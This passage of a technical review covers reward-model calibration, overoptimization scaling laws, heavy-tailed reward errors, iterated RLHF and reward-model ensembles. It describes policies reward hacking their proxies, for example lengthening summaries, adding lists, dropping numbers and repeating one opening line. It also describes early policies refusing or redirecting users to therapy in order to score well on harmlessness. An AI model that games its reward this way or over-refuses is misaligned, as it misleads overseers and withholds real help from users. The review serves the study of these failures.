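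Wang, Bukharin and colleagues therefore recommend ratings models for filtering data with a fixed cutoff. They call these models well calibrated, but scores within the right range could still be wrong, for instance if the model gave a 3 to responses that people rate 2.

### Raters who use the scale differently

One rater's 3 may be another's 4, so an average rating depends partly on who did the rating. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the effect on 150 Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each category of painting, rated the paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition, and also compared them in pairs. On a scale where 1 means that all experts produce the same ranking, agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when Zhao and colleagues equalized the number of judgments.

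The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, though a single comparison may be easier to make than a rating. The comparisons also could not be used to rank a landscape against a figure painting. Zhao and colleagues combined the two by using paintings with closely matching ratings as fixed points and placing the others around them with comparisons. Two statistical methods for doing this gave scores that differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without the fixed points. The ratings constrain the scores during the fitting to comparisons, so the scores keep their level, unlike in NVIDIA's two-stage training.

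Some disagreement between ratings and comparisons comes from what annotators focus on, not how they use the scale. In examples from *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators who compared two responses mentioned contrasts, such as one sounding a bit unnatural, while annotators who rated them mostly explained what was good about each. Averaging over more raters wouldn't remove that difference.

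### Grades and absolute scores from language models

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a probability for each grade from 1 to 9, taken from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the digits. Training on a preference pair raises the probability that a grade drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. If the chosen response is equally likely to get a 6 or a 7, and the rejected one a 5 or a 6, the chosen response gets the higher grade 75% of the time. Lowering every grade by 3 leaves this at 75%, so here too, comparisons don't determine how high the grades should be. The grades get their initial meaning from what the language model has already learned about numerical ratings.

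An additional training method teaches the model an absolute level of quality by labeling responses good, normal or bad and steering their grades toward 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3, respectively. When grades were grouped into these three bands, the original 32-billion-parameter language model had an expected calibration error of 26.7%. Training on comparisons reduced the error to 10.6%, and adding quality labels reduced it to 5.2%. The labels also moved the grades of 100 good and 100 bad responses toward opposite ends of the scale, but experts had picked these as clear cases, and a cutoff is hardest to apply to borderline ones. Adding the labels lowered ranking accuracy from 91.3% to 88.9% on RewardBench but raised it from 66.1% to 67.3% on a benchmark of answers with verifiable correctness.

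Generative judges, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, can learn absolute scores through reinforcement learning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that scores two responses for helpfulness and must also rank them. In training, it earned 4 points for the right ranking and lost points for errors in the scores and in the strength of the ranking, plus another half point if the scores contradicted the ranking. The ranking counted most, since getting both helpfulness scores wrong by two points lost the judge only 1.8 points. But in 78% of cases, all the verdicts sampled for a pair ranked the same response higher, so they earned the same reward for ranking, while the penalties for inaccurate scores could still differ.

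The judge scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3% for a judge about nine times its size. During training, the distribution of its ranking strengths also moved much closer to that of the labels, though this is only weak evidence about its absolute helpfulness scores. Most of the training data was Indian-language pairs labeled by an AI model, Gemini Flash, so any standard of helpfulness the judge learned for those languages came from Gemini. Raj and colleagues didn't check the judge against the preferences of people who speak them.

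### Whose standard

A standard learned from one group of labelers may not suit another. Suppose tax advisers and their clients agree on how much better one tax answer is than another, but the advisers' standard is 2 points higher. If an answer is 1 point above the clients' standard, 73% of clients and 27% of advisers will accept it. Score differences learned from clients also hold for advisers, because the standard cancels in the subtraction, but the zero point does not carry over. If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from both groups, the answer scores about 0, which implies a 50% acceptance rate that is wrong for both groups.

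If advisers are stricter by the same amount on every prompt, a modest number of their accept-or-reject labels is enough to correct the zero point of the scores. But if they are stricter about tax and more lenient about birthday messages, each kind of prompt needs its own correction. None of the experiments above trains a reward model on one group's standard and tests it on another's, so it is unknown how often a single correction would work.

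The standard for a good enough response may depend on who labels the data and what guidelines they follow. Zhao and colleagues describe their scale as one their experts agreed on, not a universal one. NVIDIA's guidelines reserved the "neither response is valid" label for egregious failures, such as two wrong answers to a question about time zones, and rejecting responses for less serious failures would have moved the zero. Removing unreliable labelers wouldn't necessarily leave a single standard either. In a dataset of harm ratings, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that annotators' consistency varied continuously, with no separate group of bad annotators to exclude.

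## What happens to scores under strong optimization

The more responses best-of-n sampling draws, the more likely it is to pick one that the reward model overrates. Policy training optimizes the score even more strongly and can produce responses unlike any that the labelers saw. Past some point, the proxy reward (the learned score) keeps rising while real quality levels off or falls, which is called overoptimization.

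*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually labelers preferred the summaries less as the predictions rose.

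### A gold reward model in place of people

Drawing such a curve takes many human judgments at every point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing people with a large reward model whose score they treated as the truth. Their experiment at OpenAI had three steps:

1. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher.
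2. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of these labels.
3. Gao and colleagues optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

To compare the proxy and gold scores on a common scale, Gao and colleagues shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. The labels recorded a near tie as a certain win, so they were a poor guide to how wide the gaps between proxy scores should be. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, or temperature, chosen to best match the gold model's preference probabilities on held-out pairs. They made these adjustments after the experiments, so the plots changed but the policies did not.

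They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 3.6 for 100 responses and 5.9 for 1,000. The gold score followed a different curve for each method, with constants a and b fitted to each proxy:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

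reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets the later loss. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at about 1,400 responses and return to its starting level at about 200 billion. Best-of-n sampling will never get that far in practice, but reinforcement learning can, because without a penalty its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

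Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fit. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain and can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

### Data, size and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the fitted constants changed smoothly with size. Under reinforcement learning, the constant *a* was about the same for every proxy, while *b* was smaller for larger proxies. A larger proxy therefore reduced the later losses without speeding up the early gains much.

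With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one, but one pass over four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Policy size had little effect on when overoptimization began. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

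PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimization across the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty used in the standard recipe raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty therefore worked like stopping early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, it also limits what a better temperature can do for policy training, because a higher temperature, like a higher β, would change where the policy stops on the gold curve without raising the curve.

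### The best of 100 responses

A small example connects overoptimization to miscalibration. Suppose the true quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model adds an error to each response, drawn independently from the same distribution, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring response scores about 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so this response's true quality is on average half its score, or about 1.8.

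The scores were miscalibrated before any selection. Two responses with a score gap of 2 differ in quality by only 1 on average. If labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model, they will prefer the higher-scoring one about 70% of the time, not the predicted 88%. Halving every score largely fixes this, since a gap of 1 predicts 73%. It also corrects the winning response's score, which becomes 1.8. But the same response still wins, because halving preserves the ranking.

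Best-of-100 sampling selects a worse response only because the reward model's errors differ between responses. If the model scored all 100 responses 3 points too high, sampling would still select the best one, whose true quality averages 2.5. With independent errors, it often selects a different response, which lowers the average quality by 0.7, and rescaling the scores can't recover that loss.

Halving works here because every response is equally prone to error. Suppose instead that the reward model scores plain answers perfectly, while its errors on elaborate answers have a standard deviation of 2. An elaborate answer that scores 4 is then worth 0.8 on average, because quality accounts for only a fifth of the variance in those scores. A plain answer that scores 2 is worth 2. Correcting the scores now changes which answer is chosen, but the correction requires knowing how large the reward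 model's errors tend to be for each response.

Gao and colleagues give the general formula. If quality and error are independent, normal and average zero, then

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

The best of n normal draws lies roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is about log n − 1. The gain therefore grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, which helps explain why the early gains are proportional to d.

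In the formula, expected quality always rises with the score, so it can't explain the later fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses outside the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They attribute the difference between the early slopes of the proxy and gold curves to ordinary noise. This is less certain, because the constant they fitted to each proxy should already have removed much of the effect of noise, as halving does in the example.

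### When errors have heavy tails

With normal errors, half of a very high score still comes from quality. This result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors get larger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

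Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1, while quality remains normal. An error above 20 occurs once in 8,000 responses, whereas a quality above 6 occurs once in a billion. Almost every response that scores above 20 does so because of a large error. The average quality of these responses is about 0.15, and it falls to 0.03 for scores above 100. With normal errors, responses scoring above 20 would have an average quality of 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, the gain from selection approaches zero as the threshold rises.

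The KL penalty also fails when scores have heavy tails. Suppose the reference policy's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, and a new policy raises this probability to 10/t. Its average score rises by about 10 points or more. At t = 10,000, only one response in a thousand has to change, and the KL divergence is about 0.02. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.0003. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 50. Almost all of the new policy's responses are the same quality as before, so its real quality has barely changed.

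The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues add that a bounded reward rules them out, which is another argument for percentiles and averaged sigmoids. Bounding has a drawback when real value is also heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

They examined two open reward models to see whether the problem arises in practice. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random text. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the Llama model, but would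 raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. These tests examine the tails of the scores, and without a gold standard they can only suggest that the errors are also light-tailed.

Light-tailed errors leave a puzzle. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. The likeliest explanation is that errors depend on quality. Suppose the reward model is accurate on very good and very bad responses, but makes large normal errors on those within one standard deviation of the mean. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores nearly all go to mediocre responses, and selection can't raise average quality above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit in this example as 0. It should be 1, since the highest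 scores go mostly to the best of the mediocre responses.)

If a reward model's errors are independent of quality, selecting for high scores also can't make responses worse on average. A better response then has at least as good a chance of a high score as a worse one, so average quality can't fall below its starting point, however heavy the tails of the errors. But the policy that Fu and colleagues trained on raw scores lost almost every comparison with its starting policy. Unless the training broke down, their reward model must have favored responses that were worse than average.

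### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They derive that the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

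The derivation treats training as selecting one response from a pool of responses whose qualities are independent and normally distributed. A policy that diverges from the reference policy by K can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations in quality. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M, which gains about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the reference policy brings no more real gain and risks overoptimization.

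The MIT team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which fits better. The square root of M explained only 80.3%. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies. The peak also grew slowly when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

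If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by 40%, and doubling the data from there would add less than 3%. Collecting more data of the same kind is therefore an inefficient way to make strong optimization safer.

The theory fits the experiment less well than it appears to from the numbers. None of the test responses appeared in the training data, so if qualities were really independent, the comparisons would have been useless. The proxies succeeded because they generalize from features of the text, which the theory leaves out. Aouad and colleagues also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so the curve may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. A developer can't find the peak the way they did, because that requires gold scores.

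### Reward models that write a verdict

Generative judges, also called generative reward models, choose between two responses, with or without reasoning in writing first. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied how policies for creative writing respond to such judges. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as the labels. Smaller judges learned from its verdicts, and the policies learned from the smaller judges through online DPO, in which the current policy writes two new stories for each prompt and trains on the judge's choice.

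Overoptimization appeared here too. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a reasoning judge of the same size peaked at 803 Elo points according to the gold judge and ended at 501. Across eight matched settings, policies trained by reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points from peak to end, while those trained by judges that gave only a verdict lost 60. The verdict-only judges also produced the higher peak in seven of the eight settings, although the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set.

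Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Policy size mattered more than in the OpenAI experiment. Under a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended. This comparison is loose because Gao and colleagues located peaks by KL divergence rather than training step.

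In separate runs with a verdict-only judge, lowering DPO's penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Over this range, a strong penalty mostly prevented useful learning.

The gold rating may be unreliable, however. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy under a verdict-only judge began with the same line. The gold judge is also a verdict-only model, from the same family as the smaller judges, and may share their biases. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the policy trained by the verdict-only judge 42 times, about what would be expected by chance. The policies may have overoptimized the gold judge as well.

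### Retraining the reward model

If reward models fail on responses they haven't seen, developers can collect labels on the new responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is b × d × log k higher than with one round. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 × b × d, and going from three to four adds 0.29 × b × d.

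*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a test of retraining with human judges, done before this prediction. Bai and colleagues thought their reward models became unreliable at high scores because so few training responses scored that high. To rule out the effect of having more data, they trained two policies using equally large sets of comparisons. One set came from their original models, and the other was an even mixture of original responses, best-of-n responses and responses from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

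*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured overoptimization over four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled responses to 1,000 prompts. The proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, but some overoptimization remained in every variant.

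The best results came from pooling the data from all rounds and restarting each time from the original policy. With pooling, the fourth reward model learns from four times as much data as the first. But reward models trained only on the latest round's data also improved considerably, so newer responses helped even without more data.

Starting each round from the previous round's policy was the least successful option. A policy that had already overoptimized produced less varied responses and often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. The diminishing returns agree with the log k term in Gao and colleagues' prediction, but their derivation assumes that each round starts this way.

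*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a way to retrain the reward model on the original labels, giving more weight to training responses that the current policy has become more likely to produce. This improved policies for summarization and chat. The method requires the probability that the original policy would produce each training response, and reweighting can't supply information about kinds of responses that are missing from the training data.

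### Whether miscalibration is the cause

Few of these experiments measured calibration after optimization. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* did, by comparing each policy's predicted share of wins with its actual share in human judgments. Bai and colleagues compared their policies' Elo ratings from crowdworkers with the ratings implied by the reward model's scores. The two didn't match, partly because the responses had changed. Both comparisons average over a whole policy, so they can reveal inflated scores but can't show whether gaps of a given size predict the right rate of agreement.

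Gao et al. and Wolf et al. infer miscalibration from the distance between the average proxy and gold scores. A proxy that doubles every score gap between responses can produce the same distance as one that ranks responses wrongly. Raychev et al. can't use even this measure, because they fitted the proxy and gold ratings on separate scales.

Best-of-n sampling can distinguish wrong rankings from score gaps of the wrong size, because it ignores the scale of the scores. When the gold score falls as n grows, the cause must be wrong rankings among the highest-scoring responses. Score gaps of the wrong size also can't explain why the policies in the online DPO experiments got worse, because those policies received only verdicts on which response was better.

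*SWE-RM* (2025), which presents a reward model for software engineering agents, argues that reinforcement learning on perfectly calibrated scores gives the same average update as training on actual success, and that calibration error measures the bias in the update. This argument fails for a reward model that gives every attempt the policy's overall success rate. Such a model is perfectly calibrated, but its average update is zero because no attempt scores higher than another.

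The most direct measurement of calibration during training comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor's *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). They trained a small policy on mathematics problems, using a model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the reward. They compared their method of reading this probability with the standard one, using the same 27-billion-parameter base model for both. They calibrated both methods on 1,024 answers written by other models, then left them unchanged. Over 25,600 of the policy's own answers, the expected calibration error was 0.074 for their method and 0.141 for the standard one.

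The better-calibrated reward raised accuracy on a test of 500 problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, and the other reward raised it to 75.5%. The difference between the two is within the noise of a single run. The better-calibrated reward also ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that calibration was responsible. Neither reward led to overoptimization in 100 steps of training.

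When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original policy mostly failed, the same reward became overconfident. It averaged 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The main reason was the choice of problems, because they had fitted the calibration on answers to problems of mixed difficulty. So scores can lose their calibration without strong optimization. The policy still improved, from 72.2% to 74.1%.

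Miscalibration could do more damage when it varies across prompts, because no single β then suits them all. Bai and colleagues saw a similar problem. Their policy's harmlessness scores soon reached the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within theirs. A refusal was enough to score well on a harmful request, and early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The policy was overoptimized for harmlessness prompts and underoptimized for helpfulness prompts. They partly solved this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

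## Ensembles of reward models

Policy training does the most damage where a reward model's errors are large, and a single score doesn't show where that is. To find out, developers can train an ensemble of several reward models, called members, on the same preferences. They can then lower the reward for a response when the members' scores for it disagree. If the members make different mistakes, a response that gets too high a score from one will probably not get too high a score from the rest.

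Two papers from 2023 tested this defense and got different results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, found that cautious ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. *Helping or Herding?*, a Google paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward model errors but don't eliminate it, because the members share many of their errors.

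### Combining the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules for turning the members' scores into one reward:

- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Minimum:** the lowest score.
- **Mean minus variance:** the average score minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose four of an ensemble's five members score a response at 1, and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 6. All five score another response at 1.5. The overrated response ranks higher by the mean, 2 to 1.5, but lower by the minimum, 1 to 1.5. It also ranks lower under the variance rule with λ = 0.5, because its scores have a variance of 4, which reduces its reward to 0, while the other response's reward stays at 1.5.

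Taking the minimum needs no tuning, but a single member that underrates a good response gives it a low ensemble score. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean requires a λ suited to the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same balance. Eisenstein and colleagues instead subtract the standard deviation, which doubles along with the mean.

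### Offsets between members

Comparing members' scores for one response makes sense only if the members share a baseline for the prompt, and preference pairs don't guarantee that. Suppose one member scores two responses to a prompt at 2 and 1, while another scores them at 7 and 6. Both predict the same 73% preference for the first response, but the variance between their scores is 6.25 for each response, entirely because of a prompt offset of 5.

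Offsets don't change the ranking under the mean, because they add the same amount to every response's average. But the minimum keeps taking the score of the member with the low offset. If that member scores two responses at 2 and 1 and the other member scores them at 7 and 9, the minimum is 2 and 1, so the other member's opposite ranking has no effect.

The variance can mislead as well. Suppose one member scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 7 and 4. The first response looks more disputed, with a variance of 6.25 against 2.25. But subtracting 5 from the second member's scores gives 2 and −1, so the members differ only on the second response. Subtracting 3 instead gives 4 and 1, so they differ only on the first. The training data allow either shift because they constrain only the gap between the two scores, and the members disagree about whether that gap is 1 or 3.

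Eisenstein and colleagues deal with this during training, by adding a penalty to the loss:

η × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))², with η = 0.01.

In the opening example, the penalty pulls each member's scores toward 0.5 and −0.5. (The paper adds this term to an objective that training maximizes, which would push the sums away from zero, so the sign is presumably a misprint.) Unlike Hong and colleagues' batch-wise penalty, this one sets a level for each prompt. This makes scores comparable across ensemble members but not across prompts. On new prompts, each member's level still depends on how it generalizes.

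Coste and colleagues do not describe such a step. Their ensemble members started from the same network and probably had similar offsets, but part of the penalized variance may have come from differences in offset rather than from real disagreement.

### Members that differ only in fine-tuning

Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of people. This 7-billion-parameter model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, the researchers then flipped 25% of the labels, which is about how often human annotators disagree. They trained the ensemble's five members on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

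The main best-of-n test used ensembles of reward models with 44 million parameters each and up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with the average single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by 70% to 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in a score, which depend on where the score's zero lies. With noisy labels, the ensemble's choice had a higher gold score than a single model's choice on about 58% of prompts, and all three rules gave nearly the same result. With members of 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance rule. Most of the benefit in best-of-n sampling therefore came from averaging, and the more cautious rules added little.

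Cautious rules for combining scores made more difference in policy training with PPO. With noisy labels and the smallest members, policies trained on the mean won 51% of comparisons with policies trained on a single model, while those trained with the variance rule won 59%. With the largest members, the figures were 56% and 63%. No rule fully prevented overoptimization without a KL penalty. A penalty of 0.01 was enough with the minimum or the variance rule, but training with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

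The variance among members during training helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% under the variance rule. The policy trained on the mean was drifting toward responses the members disagreed about. Four members generally did better than three, and a fifth added little.

### Members that differ from pretraining onward

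Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensemble members built on one pretrained model are too similar. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. They then built ensembles of five whose members differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed.

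Two tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between an assistant's answers. In a third task, the reward models scored news summaries for consistency with the article. These models learned from labels on single examples, so their scores had no undetermined offset.

On held-out data, the 25 models for a task were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. Their scores diverged on responses that one of them had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, its picks averaged 2.88 by its own scoring, 2.63 when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 when scored by models from other runs. Scoring with models from the same pretraining run therefore exposed only about half as much inflation as scoring with models from other runs.

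Eisenstein and colleagues measured the quality of the selected summaries with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. The table shows how often this larger model scored the ensemble's pick above a response from the starting policy. A single reward model's picks scored higher than the starting policy's responses 85.3% of the time.

| Combination rule | Members differ in fine-tuning seed | Members differ in pretraining seed |
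|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

The choice of ensemble members mattered more than the rule for combining their scores, and the plain mean did best. In policy training, ensembles delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. A larger reward model scored policies trained on the assistant task with the smallest reward models. When the KL penalty was halved from 0.05 to 0.025, the score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for policies trained on a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 for those trained on the mean of members with different fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for those trained on the mean of members with different pretraining seeds. The language model PaLM 2, used as a separate judge, detected more overoptimization than the larger reward model did, probably because the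 larger reward model had learned some of the same errors as the members.

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the policies' writing that every ensemble member rewarded. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training on an ensemble with different pretraining seeds, about half of the policy's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. The members agreed in rewarding these changes, so there was no disagreement for any aggregation rule to penalize. Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

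### Why the verdicts differ

The papers' results differ less than their conclusions do. Coste and colleagues report that ensembles nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, but in policy training the ensembles also needed a KL penalty.

The remaining difference probably comes from the kind of error in each experiment. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the noise favored no particular style. Each member then trained for five epochs on the noisy data, and its seed influenced which random quirks it learned. Averaging works well against such errors because they differ between members. Human preferences can also contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. Every member learns these whatever its seed, so averaging does not remove them.

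The studies also measured quality differently. In the gold-reward setup, the model that supplied the labels also scored the results. If that model scored long answers too highly, an ensemble with the same bias would look accurate. Eisenstein and colleagues found the shared errors by examining the policies' outputs rather than relying on a score.

They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, and note that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have found the most overrated responses at its KL divergence. Incomplete training is unlikely to be the main reason, because Coste and colleagues extended some runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps and their ensembles stayed stable. A direct test would change only the source of the labels, which neither experiment did.

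### One formula for the three rules

In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived the three combination rules from a single formula. They replace a response's score with a probability distribution p over its possible rewards. An imaginary adversary may swap p for a gloomier distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The lowest total that the adversary can reach becomes the response's reward:

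minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL divergence of Q from p] = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average under p. The adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r) × exp(−r/β). This has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, except that it favors low rewards instead of high ones.

If β is very large, the adversary can hardly move away from p, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the worst case, which for an ensemble is the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the result is exactly

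mean − variance / (2β),

which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

When β = 1, a response whose reward has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 gets an adjusted reward of 2 − 2.25/2 = 0.875. A response with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets 1.48, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean. If β exceeds about 2.2, the first response ranks higher.

The variance rule can be too pessimistic when the scores are far from normally distributed. With β = 1, for the response that four members scored at 1 and one at 6, the exact formula gives 1.22, which is between the minimum and the mean. The variance rule gives 0, which is lower than any member's score.

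Hahami and colleagues propose using the KL penalty coefficient as β, so that developers don't have to tune λ. They acknowledge that the two coefficients do different jobs and need not be equal, and the earlier experiments suggest that they should differ. Coste and colleagues got good results with a KL penalty of 0.01 and λ = 0.5, whereas the formula would set λ to 50 with that penalty. The uncertain response in the example would then get a reward of −110.5.

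Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five members and normally distributed scores, the estimate is typically off by 71% of the true variance. In the example, the penalty of 1.125 could easily come out at 0.33, and the uncertain response would rank first again.

The formula doesn't show that caution is right. Hahami and colleagues also use a Bayesian argument to derive its mirror image, β log E[exp(r/β)]. In this version uncertainty raises the reward, to 3.125 in the example. Averaging the usual training objective over the possible rewards gives the mean, because the objective is linear in the reward. Caution makes sense if a developer distrusts the distribution itself, for instance because policy training favors responses whose rewards the distribution overestimates.

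### Errors that members share

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyzed how much an ensemble can achieve when its members' errors are correlated. They treat each member's score as the response's true quality, plus a prompt offset, plus an error that varies between responses. If J members have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

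σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J) = σ² / J_eff, where J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

The effective size J_eff is the number of independent members that would reduce the error as much as the ensemble does. With ρ = 0.5, five members have an effective size of 1.7, and adding more can't raise it above 2. A formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) converts J_eff into accuracy. If each member alone picks the better response 84% of the time and ρ is 0.5, five members together reach 90%, and a larger ensemble can't exceed 92%.

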